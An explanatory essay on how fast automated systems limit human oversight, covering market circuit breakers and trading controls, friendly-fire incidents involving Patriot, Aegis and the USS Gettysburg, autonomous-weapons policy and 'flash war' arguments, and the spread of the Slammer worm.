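The oldest of these brakes, introduced after the crash of October 1987, stops all US share trading when the S&P 500 falls a set percentage below its previous close. It had tripped only once before 2020, in October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*, so it did not halt trading in the 2010 flash crash. The exchanges lowered its thresholds in 2012. Under the current rules, described in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges with advisers from trading firms, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

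A 15-minute halt gives staff time to work through the questions that trading firms paused to answer in 2010. A common halt stops selling as well as buying, so it doesn't leave the market short of buyers the way the firms' separate pauses did.

After the flash crash, US exchanges added a brake for individual shares, called limit up–limit down. Their software takes a share's average price over the previous five minutes and blocks any trade priced too far from it. For most large companies, the limit is 5 per cent either way for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. ICI, a trade body for investment funds, explains that the pauses allow for "more fundamental price moves".

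The band works at machine speed without anyone's attention, while the pause gives people time. Such a band would have stopped the BATS shares far above $0.0002. It would not have stopped the Goldman Sachs mini flash crash of October 2008, because a fall of 1.6 per cent is well within the band.

### Limits inside trading firms

Other rules apply inside each firm, before its orders reach an exchange. SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires US brokers' software to refuse any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The SEC adopted the rule in 2010 and later used it to fine Knight Capital. Credit and capital limits cap exposure however long people take to respond, though they don't shorten the delay.

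*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more detailed. It requires firms to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders on every exchange at once, which it calls "kill functionality", and to know which program and which trader or client sent each order. Before releasing a new algorithm, firms must limit how many instruments it can trade, on how many exchanges, and how large its orders and positions can grow, which makes the release a kind of staged rollout. Both the trader and independent risk staff, who must not report to that trader, must watch the trading in real time.

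One European rule comes close to restoring human review. After an algorithm has repeated its strategy a set number of times, a throttle must switch the trading system off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If staff hesitate to restart it, the firm only misses trades. Hesitating to use a kill switch can be ruinous, because the program keeps running until somebody acts. A throttle would have let Knight's staff diagnose their router while it was off.

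Alerts must reach staff within five seconds of an event. A companion regulation for exchanges, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), explains that alerts must be as close to instant as technology allows to be effective. Five seconds is quick enough for a fault like Knight's. At its average rate of loss, the firm would have lost about $850,000 by then. But a mini flash crash is over well before five seconds, so an alert could only help people investigate it afterwards. The five-second limit also doesn't include the time staff need to decide what to do.

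These rules did not prevent a flash crash in the Nordic markets in May 2022. A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's software blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The software had shown a warning and waited for a response, so a person was in the loop, but the trader could dismiss the warning without reading all of it.

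The crash led ESMA and national regulators to review firms' controls in 2024. ESMA found that most firms had them, but that practices often differed and were "not always robust". Its non-binding briefing treats hard blocks, which traders cannot override, as compulsory, and soft blocks, which warn traders but let them go ahead, as strongly recommended. ESMA also expects firms to add up the small orders an algorithm sends and compare the total with the original order, so that a program stuck in a loop, as Knight's was, cannot keep trading.

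### How the halts have performed

The single-share bands were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower. In the first 15 minutes, shares in more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10 per cent below their previous close, according to an SEC research note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The same happened to more than two-fifths of the companies in the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange. The bands set off 1,278 trading pauses. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds whose own shares trade on an exchange), an average of more than three each.

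Dealers normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, safeguards against a catastrophic sell-off kept nearly half of the shares that these funds held from trading at the New York Stock Exchange's opening. Without those prices, dealers could not tell what a fund was worth. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings, according to the SEC's chair, quoted in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. The falls in fund prices then set off more brakes on trading.

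The late openings were only one cause. A large fund that follows the NASDAQ-100 also swung wildly, although all Nasdaq shares opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses in funds to a surge in trading and a retreat by the firms that usually stand ready to trade. ICI blamed flaws in the trading rules rather than the design of the funds. Its members had an interest in that conclusion, but the heads of two exchange groups agreed with it. Most of the pauses were in securities that had no trade in the opening auction, and in 2016 the exchanges changed how they set the first price band of the day for these securities.

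The market-wide halt had its own test in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. It tripped on four days, each time at the 7 per cent threshold. The working group's timeline gives these times and results:

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
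| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which trading had halted. The bad news was real and a pause could not change it, so the lower closes do not mean the halts failed. The index never reached the 13 per cent threshold. The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though its advisers came from firms with a stake in the rules, including Citadel Securities and Virtu. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* gives a more mixed account. Just after trading resumed, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

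A halt could also cause the panic it is meant to prevent, because traders who fear being trapped may rush to sell as the threshold approaches and so trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders instead tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020. This evidence is weak because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, too soon for anyone to see it coming during the session.

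The exchanges found one fault to fix. Before three of the four halts, S&P 500 futures had fallen overnight by 5 per cent, the most CME Group then allowed, so traders could not see how much further prices might drop. CME has since widened the overnight limit to 7 per cent. It now reopens futures ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, which gives share traders a fresh price to consider before they resume.

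Investors sometimes want less of this protection. In August 2026, the Taiwan Stock Exchange shortened its cooling-off periods after investors complained that long pauses had kept them from adjusting their holdings during a sell-off, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity*.

### A race over millionths of a second

Halts don't slow ordinary trading. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, a 2015 paper by Cramton, Budish and Shim, proposed slowing it by replacing continuous trading with an auction every tenth of a second.

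Their argument starts from pairs of investments that should move together, such as S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that follows the same index. When the futures price jumps, every standing offer on the fund is briefly out of date. The firms that posted those offers race to cancel them, while other firms race to trade at the old price, which is known as sniping. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so somebody wins even if all the firms are equally fast. With *N* such firms, one of which posted the offer, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, give the odds against that firm:

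*Chance of being sniped = (N − 1) ÷ N*

With ten firms, the chance is 90 per cent. Firms that post offers cover this risk by charging investors a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Faster equipment doesn't remove the risk. The median opportunity in the futures and the fund lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit per unit stayed about the same.

In the proposed auctions, all orders that arrive within the same tenth of a second count as simultaneous and trade at a single price. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals gains only if news breaks in the last 10 microseconds of an interval, which happens once in 10,000 times if news arrives at random. Firms would therefore have to compete by offering better prices.

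A tenth of a second is less than half the time people need to click on a bull's eye, so these auctions would not bring human judgement back into individual trades. They might still help overseers indirectly. The three economists expected that programmers would no longer have a reason to make code less reliable to gain speed, and that regulators would get a clearer record of events.

At first, nobody could measure whole races between traders, because ordinary market data show only the winners. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used 2.2 billion London Stock Exchange messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel orders for the same share at the same price, at almost the same moment, and some succeeded while others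 failed.

Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A person takes at least 23,000 times that long to click a mouse. In about 4 per cent of races the loser's message had arrived first, but small random delays in the exchange's computers put the winner's ahead. Races made up about 22 per cent of the trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82 per cent of them.

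The average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all trading, the races cost roughly 0.005 per cent, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending them would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent. They estimate the total at stake in the world's share markets at about $5 billion a year (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion), a rough figure because it extrapolates from nine weeks of London data to every other exchange. They accept that households saving for retirement need not worry about the cost, though large investors have more reason to.

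### Why most exchanges still trade continuously

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a simpler remedy at the US exchange IEX, which delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. During the delay, the exchange's software can update certain standing orders before a sniper's order arrives. The delay is about one 660th of the time a person needs to click, so it affects only the competition between machines.

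Slowing one exchange may also move the problem to another. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay on one exchange concentrates the better-informed traders on its faster rival. Investors on the faster exchange could then get worse prices.

Aldridge's main objection to auctions is that no new price can form between them, so prices are slow to reflect news. She cites a 2019 ESMA review of European auctions, which found that 99.9 per cent of orders followed prices set elsewhere. But those auctions run alongside continuous markets, so the finding doesn't show how a market with only auctions would work.

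Taiwan provides better evidence, because its stock exchange ran auctions every five seconds until 23 March 2020 and then switched to continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues compared shares in its 100 largest companies with Korean shares over the same period. After the switch, the risk of sniping and the overall cost of trading both rose. The increase was greatest in heavily traded shares, while in less traded ones other savings cancelled it out. Prices did not become clearly more or less accurate.

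Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) drew the opposite conclusion from the same switch. It found that the number of shares on offer had more than doubled and the gap between buying and selling prices had narrowed. The firm makes money from continuous trading, but its conclusion has some independent support. A 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, which Aldridge summarises, found that continuous trading made smaller companies' shares easier to trade and their prices more accurate. However, faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in those shares lost more.

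The studies do not establish that auctions are better for everyone, because they cover different shares and measure cost in different ways, and the switch came in the same month as the pandemic crash. But for the largest shares, the study with a Korean comparison group is stronger evidence for auctions than Citadel's before-and-after figures are against them. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) cites a similar trade-off in German electricity, where research on market data suggests that auctions would reduce trading volume but produce better prices at lower cost.

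That loss of volume helps explain why exchanges have resisted. They earn fees on each trade, and volume rose in Taiwan after the switch. They also sell speed, through fast data feeds and space for traders' computers near their own. Budish, Lee and Shim, in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, show in a model that this income can keep an inefficient design in place even when a better one is available. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that no major exchange has adopted frequent auctions. The US operator Cboe won approval in 2021 to hold them on one of its smaller exchanges, but it planned to keep continuous trading alongside them.

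### Programs that learn and markets that never close

Regulators wrote most of these controls for programs with fixed rules. ESMA's 2026 briefing notes that some firms now use deep learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms turn into orders, often with no human intervention. The EU's AI Act does not currently class trading as a high-risk use of AI, though the EU reviews that list every year, so the older trading rules are still the main controls on these systems. Under those rules, firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA gives retraining as an example. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. A firm that buys an algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

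The coordinated halts do not apply outside regular hours, so longer trading hours would leave more trading without them. In November 2024 the SEC approved 24X, a stock exchange that planned to open for 23 hours each weekday, and larger exchanges have made similar plans. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, points out the lack of coverage and proposes extending the halts to the early session. In March 2020, prices moved far enough before the regular session to hit the futures limits.

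Cryptocurrency markets already run day and night, on separate exchanges with no common halt. On 10 October 2025, prices fell after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, and the exchanges' software began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade. Each forced sale pushed the price closer to the level at which the next customer's position would close, much as stop-loss orders can in futures. Within about a day, the exchanges had closed more than $19 billion of positions. CME's software can interrupt such a chain by pausing trading in a whole futures contract, but if one crypto exchange paused, the others would keep trading.

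## Air and missile defence: seconds to decide

An air-defence crew cannot pause an attack to work out what is happening. If a ship's crew holds fire because something looks wrong, the ship may sink, and if they fire too soon, they may kill people on their own side. A trading firm that stops its software when something looks wrong loses only some business. Exchanges were also able to cancel the most extreme trades of the 2010 flash crash, but nobody can reverse either of the crew's mistakes.

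### Where the seconds go

The time available depends first on how far away the defenders detect a threat and how fast it approaches.

*Warning time = detection range ÷ closing speed*

The curve of the Earth hides a sea-skimming missile until it is close. A radar 25 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at five metres only once it comes within about 30 km. At 850 metres a second, two and a half times the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 35 seconds.

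The crew cannot spend all 35 seconds deciding. Suppose their interceptor flies at 1,000 metres a second and has to hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship. The missile reaches that point after 29 seconds and the interceptor needs five to get there, which leaves 24 seconds to notice the missile, identify it, decide and launch. To leave time for a second shot, with five seconds to see whether the first one worked, they have to launch the first within about six seconds. Real interceptors take time to accelerate, so the crew would have even less time than this.

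Raising the radar gives people more time to decide. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres can detect the same missile about 235 km away, more than four and a half minutes before it arrives.

The planned US homeland missile shield, Golden Dome, has a similar problem on a larger scale. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit long-range missiles while their engines are still burning, which lasts roughly three to five minutes. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, the sensors take 45 seconds to confirm a launch and its course, and the interceptors fly at 4 km a second. An interceptor that leaves at once can reach a missile 540 km away. If officials take 30 seconds to approve the shot, its reach falls to 420 km and the area it covers shrinks by about 40 per cent. The shield would then need about 65 per cent more interceptors for the same coverage.

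This rough calculation shows why designers would be tempted to eliminate the 30 seconds. Those seconds would matter far less against a warhead already coasting through space on a flight of about half an hour.

### What the operator can do

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory who had worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies each object but fires only if the operator authorises the shot, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever it classes as a valid target unless the operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

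Hawley's main criticism is that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing. Once it is on, operators have few chances to influence what the computer does. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly objects to hit by mistake. Patriot works much lower, among airliners and friendly jets. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, official guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode.

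That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Scuds arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of the defence, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley recalls reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no disasters, and the Army came out of the war confident in automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against relying on it, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

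Aegis, which links the radar and missiles on US cruisers and destroyers, offers more settings. The crew can write rules in advance for what counts as a threat, such as an object's speed, height and direction. In most settings a person still has to fire. In the most automatic one, the ship fires at any object that fits the rules unless somebody intervenes.

The Phalanx gun is a ship's last defence, with a range of about 1.5 km. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and shoots at fast incoming objects by itself, and the operator can only tell it to hold fire. A missile travelling at 850 metres a second covers 1.5 km in under two seconds, which leaves little time to intervene. The operator's main decision is therefore whether to switch the gun to automatic, and they can make it calmly, well before any missile appears.

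### Patriot in 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for that label were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, not on the ones Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew sent a signal to the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should answer with a code, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did so.

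Every check that might have corrected the label failed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could communicate only by radio through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider airspace.

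The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the symbol had been right, waiting could have killed them. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that an American investigation found no negligence by the crew.

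According to the British account, people launched the missile, and they had far longer to think than the crew of a ship under attack from a sea-skimming missile. The extra time helped little because they had almost no information to judge by except the computer's label.

Commanders then tried to give people time for a second look by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", and the first launcher to become ready fired. According to Hawley, the officer had only wanted to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode.

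There was no ballistic missile to hit. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target, and the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot died. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board had judged the evidence with hindsight. The improvised pause also meant that an order to get ready now had the effect of an order to fire, although its wording had not changed.

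The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two wrongful shots amount to only one for every 20,500 friendly flights. But they made up 18 per cent of the 11 US engagements counted by Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, because real missiles were so rare. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the number of mistakes had stayed the same, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent.

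The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that US air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed. The board recommended giving operators more control. It expected future wars to involve simultaneous missile and aircraft attacks, which would give operators more to sort out without giving them more time.

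Hawley's 2007 report traces the crews' trust in the machine to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army's inquiry criticised the training for relying on rote drills and called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. A military briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) added that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

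The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if its manual calls for human control. He came to doubt that even well-trained people could supervise such a system reliably, because they cannot stay alert for so long or keep a full enough picture of the situation in their heads. He still thinks defending against a large missile attack requires a high degree of automation.

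After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. This restored human approval, but ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to ask for permission, so Hawley judged that the rule had effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

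The Army also taught crews to question the computer's classifications and added oversight of firing decisions. It did not lengthen training much, and crews in later tests of new software still made similar mistakes when events departed from the script.

### Misread data and missing data

Unlike the Patriot crew, who believed a wrong label, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes misread correct information on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and they took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

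The Navy's investigators attributed the misreading largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead uses the shootdown to support a theory that flaws in procurement and software development contribute to military accidents. The ship's displays partly support that theory. They showed altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare successive readings during a battle. With a better display, they might have noticed the mistake within the same four minutes.

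In December 2024, the crew of the USS Gettysburg had poor information and did not know it. The cruiser was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December, the Gettysburg fired at two of the carrier's own F/A-18 jets as they came in to land. The first crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

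The crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing for weeks, and the data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The sailors on watch believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that a radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble, and that the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before the engagement. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, so the crews had had little practice together.

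Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. On the carrier, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as a missile. But the officer in charge of the carrier's watch did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute. As at Knight Capital, people noticed that something was wrong but were slow to act on it.

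Investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and the Navy relieved him of command. The Navy also found that the IFF fault affected other ships, so punishing only the captain would not have fixed the problem on those ships. It spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

Friendly fire continued in 2026, though the known cases do not point to automatic ground or ship defences. On 2 March, during the US war with Iran, three US F-15E jets went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, blamed Kuwaiti air defences in its statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). People familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected a Kuwaiti fighter rather than a ground battery (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected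 of Shooting Down US F-15s*). One report said a single fighter shot down all three jets, but the defence publisher Janes described it as uncorroborated.

*Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a US F-16 crashed in the Middle East on 4 December after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. The pilot ejected. If pilots fired in both cases, which is not yet certain for Kuwait, then having a person at the trigger was not enough to prevent either incident. Some air defence mistakes come from failing to tell friend from enemy, and people make those mistakes too.

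### Rules for weapons that defend

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement in advance, by deciding where and when to switch a system on, so a person does not have to approve each shot. The system must keep its attacks within the time and area its operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions.

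A US Defense Department directive requires the military to get approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before developing most autonomous weapons, and to get senior approval again before fielding them. Systems that defend a crewed ship or a staffed base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle are exempt from these senior approvals if an operator supervises them and their targets are objects, not people. Exempt systems must still follow the ordinary approval and testing rules.

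The exemption makes sense for an incoming missile, which has nobody aboard and leaves no time for a committee to deliberate. It gives less protection when the system mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile, because it then treats the aircraft as an object, as the Patriot computer did with the Tornado. Another clause deals more directly with what went wrong in 2003. It requires controls that make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform by itself, information that the officer who ordered the launchers to ready needed.

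The policy is under revision. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A Senate defence bill would put some of the directive's testing and reporting rules into law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what human judgement would involve.

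In November 2026, governments agreed at the UN to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, international forums have never agreed on a definition of these weapons. The treatment of defensive systems will matter a great deal, because a rule requiring human approval for every shot would prevent crews from using the Phalanx gun as designed. A broad exemption for defence, however, could cover almost any weapon that its owner described as defensive.

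### Could a war escalate like a flash crash?

In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's early policies on autonomous weapons, argues that opposing automated forces could react to each other faster than leaders could follow, much as trading programs did in the flash crash. He calls this a "flash war" and considers it worse than a single mistaken shot. Markets have circuit breakers to halt trading, but no authority can halt two opposing armies, and an army that paused alone might be easier to attack.

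Whether such a chain grows depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose each side's systems answer an attack with *r* times the force they have just received. After *n* replies, the force is:

*Force = first attack × rⁿ*

If *r* is 1.5, the tenth reply is about 58 times as large as the first attack. If *r* is 0.8, it is about a tenth as large and the fighting dies down. A flash war would therefore require both sides to have systems that can attack without approval, attack in response to the other side's actions, and together return more force than they receive.

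Today's air defences, such as Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx, mostly destroy things that are already flying towards them, and an interceptor that hits a missile gives the other side nothing new to respond to. Mistakes are more dangerous, because an automatic defence that shot down another country's aircraft could give that country a reason to retaliate, and its leaders might not know whether the shot was an accident.

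Distance and limited missile stocks also slow escalation. A missile flying at 850 metres a second takes about six minutes to travel 300 km, so ten successive replies would take about an hour. That is still short, but it gives people time to intervene and is far longer than the 13 minutes of the flash crash. Launchers also run out of missiles, whereas a trading program can send and cancel orders almost without limit.

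Past crises give some further reason for doubt, because people decided how to respond to the first event. Iran did not go to war with the United States over Flight 655. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American missile launch. Scharre's *Army of None* recounts that this happened at a tense point in the Cold War, three weeks after the Soviet military had shot down an airliner with 269 people aboard. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm. These cases suggest that human delay can prevent escalation, which supports Scharre's warning about removing it, but they don't show how automated forces would have behaved.

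The argument is more convincing for cheap drones at close range. Two groups of drones a kilometre apart, closing at 50 metres a second, meet in 20 seconds. If each group has permission to attack whatever attacks it, a local fight could begin and end before either commander understood why. That fight could grow into a wider war at the same speed only if governments also let automated systems order strikes at longer range. Nobody has yet observed a flash war, and the risk of one depends heavily on how much of that authority governments hand over.

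### A minimum time to decide

Guaranteeing people some time before a weapon acts could prevent both mistaken shots and runaway escalation. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes that an autonomous system hold for a fixed period before any high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives. A separate mechanism would enforce the hold, ideally with hardware that the AI does not control, so that an enemy who deceived the AI could not bypass the hold. Low-risk actions, such as moving a sensor, would need no approval.

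Oktenli argues that current US policy requires human judgement but provides no mechanism to ensure it. If a system finishes an action before its supervisor can step in, the commander is responsible for a decision he or she never made. Oktenli does not want to slow everything to human speed, though, because he thinks that would give the advantage to an enemy who did not do the same.

A hold suits attacks better than defence. A commander can usually retry a planned drone strike that was aborted because nobody approved it, but if a ship's gun aborts for the same reason, the missile still arrives. For a defensive weapon, more time to decide has to come from earlier warning. Gaining ten seconds against a missile travelling at 850 metres a second means detecting it 8.5 km farther away. For the ship in the earlier example, that would mean raising the radar from 25 to about 50 metres, or relying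 on an aircraft to see over the horizon.

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that keeping people in fast systems will make those systems worse. The title comes from a television comedy in which two women wrapping chocolates on a speeding conveyor belt hide the ones they miss. Hill and Gerras expect officers to behave similarly when decisions arrive too fast. Some will approve recommendations in batches without knowing what is in them. Others will accept whatever the AI suggests, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. The military would then have the delays of human approval without much human judgement, and might still believe that a person was in control.

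Hill and Gerras's argument is largely a prediction about future wars, but Patriot's history supports part of it. Crews deferred to the computer, and the improvised standby order made the system harder to understand. Hill and Gerras also cite reports that Israel used an AI system called Lavender to select bombing targets in Gaza. One officer said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Another said the supply of targets was endless, with 36,000 more waiting. Reviewing those at 20 seconds each would take one person 200 hours without a break.

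They conclude that weapons able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable, and that an AI designed to limit risk to people might even make more compassionate choices than a hurried officer. Lavender is weak support for that conclusion because the army chose how quickly targets were reviewed. Reviewers spent 20 seconds on each target because of how much reviewing the army wanted done in a day, and commanders could have assigned more reviewers or approved fewer strikes. A ship's crew has only 24 seconds to respond to a sea-skimming missile because the missile travels at 850 metres a second and the height of the radar limits how far away it can be detected.

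## Cyber attack and automated response

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between machines over a network, without anyone having to open a file or click a link. It gives no advance warning of the kind radar gives of an approaching missile.

### Slammer

Shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, a worm known as Slammer or Sapphire began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, calculated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. The worm infected more than 90 per cent of the machines that had the flaw within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

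Slammer spread quickly because it was small and did not wait for replies. The whole worm was 376 bytes and fitted into a single packet, the unit in which the Internet carries data. An infected machine sent that packet to one random address after another without pausing, and any vulnerable machine that received it started doing the same. Code Red, a worm of 2001, had to open a connection to each target and wait for a reply, so network delays slowed it and the number of infected machines took about 37 minutes to double. Slammer was limited only by the capacity of its victims' Internet connections, and the average infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second.

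A one-minute delay let Slammer multiply about 133-fold, according to the growth formula given earlier, or between 80-fold and 256-fold allowing for the uncertainty in its doubling time. Code Red would have grown by 2 per cent in the same minute, and only about threefold in an hour. Keeping Slammer's growth below tenfold would have required somebody to notice, identify and block it within 28 seconds, at half past midnight on a Saturday, New York time. The worm's growth slowed after about three minutes, but only because its own traffic was clogging the networks and more of its packets were reaching machines it had already infected.

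Network staff reacted quickly by human standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that Slammer used. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that these filters reduced the traffic but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could infect. The filters also caused unusually little disruption, since little else of importance used that port. If Slammer had used the port that carries web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm.

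The Slammer worm contained no code to destroy or steal anything, but its traffic alone put cash machines out of service, led to cancelled flights and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle. A worm that stopped scanning after ten minutes could have done more harm, because it could have lain dormant on 75,000 machines while investigators spent hours or days identifying the attack.

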